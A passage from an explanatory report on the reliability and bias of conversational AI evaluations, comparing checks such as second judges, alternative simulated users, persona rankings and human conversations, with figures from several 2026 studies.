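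Low stability can also point to a fault in the set-up. The debate test, which had a reliability of 0.74, cut off each message at 512 tokens. When the researchers removed the limit, reliability rose to 0.93, and the new ranking correlated only weakly with the old one (ρ = 0.21). They would have learned little about persuasion by comparing the original ranking with those from the other tests.

Over many repetitions, a noisy but unbiased evaluation is right on average, while a stable but biased one is not. But a developer usually has the result of only one repetition. Noise is also easier to fix than bias, since it shrinks with more conversations.

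### Checks for errors that repeat

Finding a constant error means changing whatever might cause it, or comparing the results with evidence from people.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| People rate the stored conversations | A bias in the judge | An unrealistic simulated user |
| A second judge rates them | A bias that only one judge has | A bias that both judges share |
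| A second simulated user holds new conversations | Results that depend on the model playing the user | Faults common to simulated users |
| The evaluator ranks models separately by persona | An order that depends on the kind of user | Kinds of user that no persona represents |
| People hold the conversations | Simulated users who behave unlike people | Groups missing from the sample of people |

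Ranking by persona takes the least extra work, because it uses conversations that the evaluator already has. A second judge requires only new ratings of those conversations, but the VERA-MH figures suggested that it should be a different model from the first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge. In the persuasion study, a second judge from another developer reproduced two rankings almost exactly (ρ of at least 0.97) and a third less closely (0.73). CoMPASS's two judges agreed on the order of the models but not on the scores, so evaluators need to compare judges on both.

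Changing the simulated user can shift scores by far more than the variation between repeated runs would suggest. In Seshadri and colleagues' test, the agent's success rate was 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5, although the standard deviation over three runs was at most 3.5 points with any user model. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested the same agent with seven simulated users, and its average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796.

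An agent can also get the same score with two simulated users when at least one of them is behaving wrongly. On Jain and Sandhu's telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with each of two simulated users, but one followed all its instructions in 74 per cent of conversations and the other in only 47 per cent. The most common error overall was volunteering information before the agent asked for it, which made the agent's job easier but barely changed its score.

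Evidence from real users can expose errors that other checks miss. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated user to excuse one agent's mistakes, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. Four existing sets of checks for simulated users failed to detect the change, but a comparison with a ranking based on real users' reactions did detect it.

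Conversations with people can also improve the simulated user. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations between people and nine AI assistants, and tested whether ratings from simulated conversations matched the people's own. With a basic simulated user, ρ was 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for writing documents. With a detailed profile of each person's knowledge, preferences or writing style, ρ rose to 0.77 and 0.70. Running the simulation cost less than 3 per cent as much as the human evaluation, but the researchers drew the profiles from the human conversations, so they had to collect those first.
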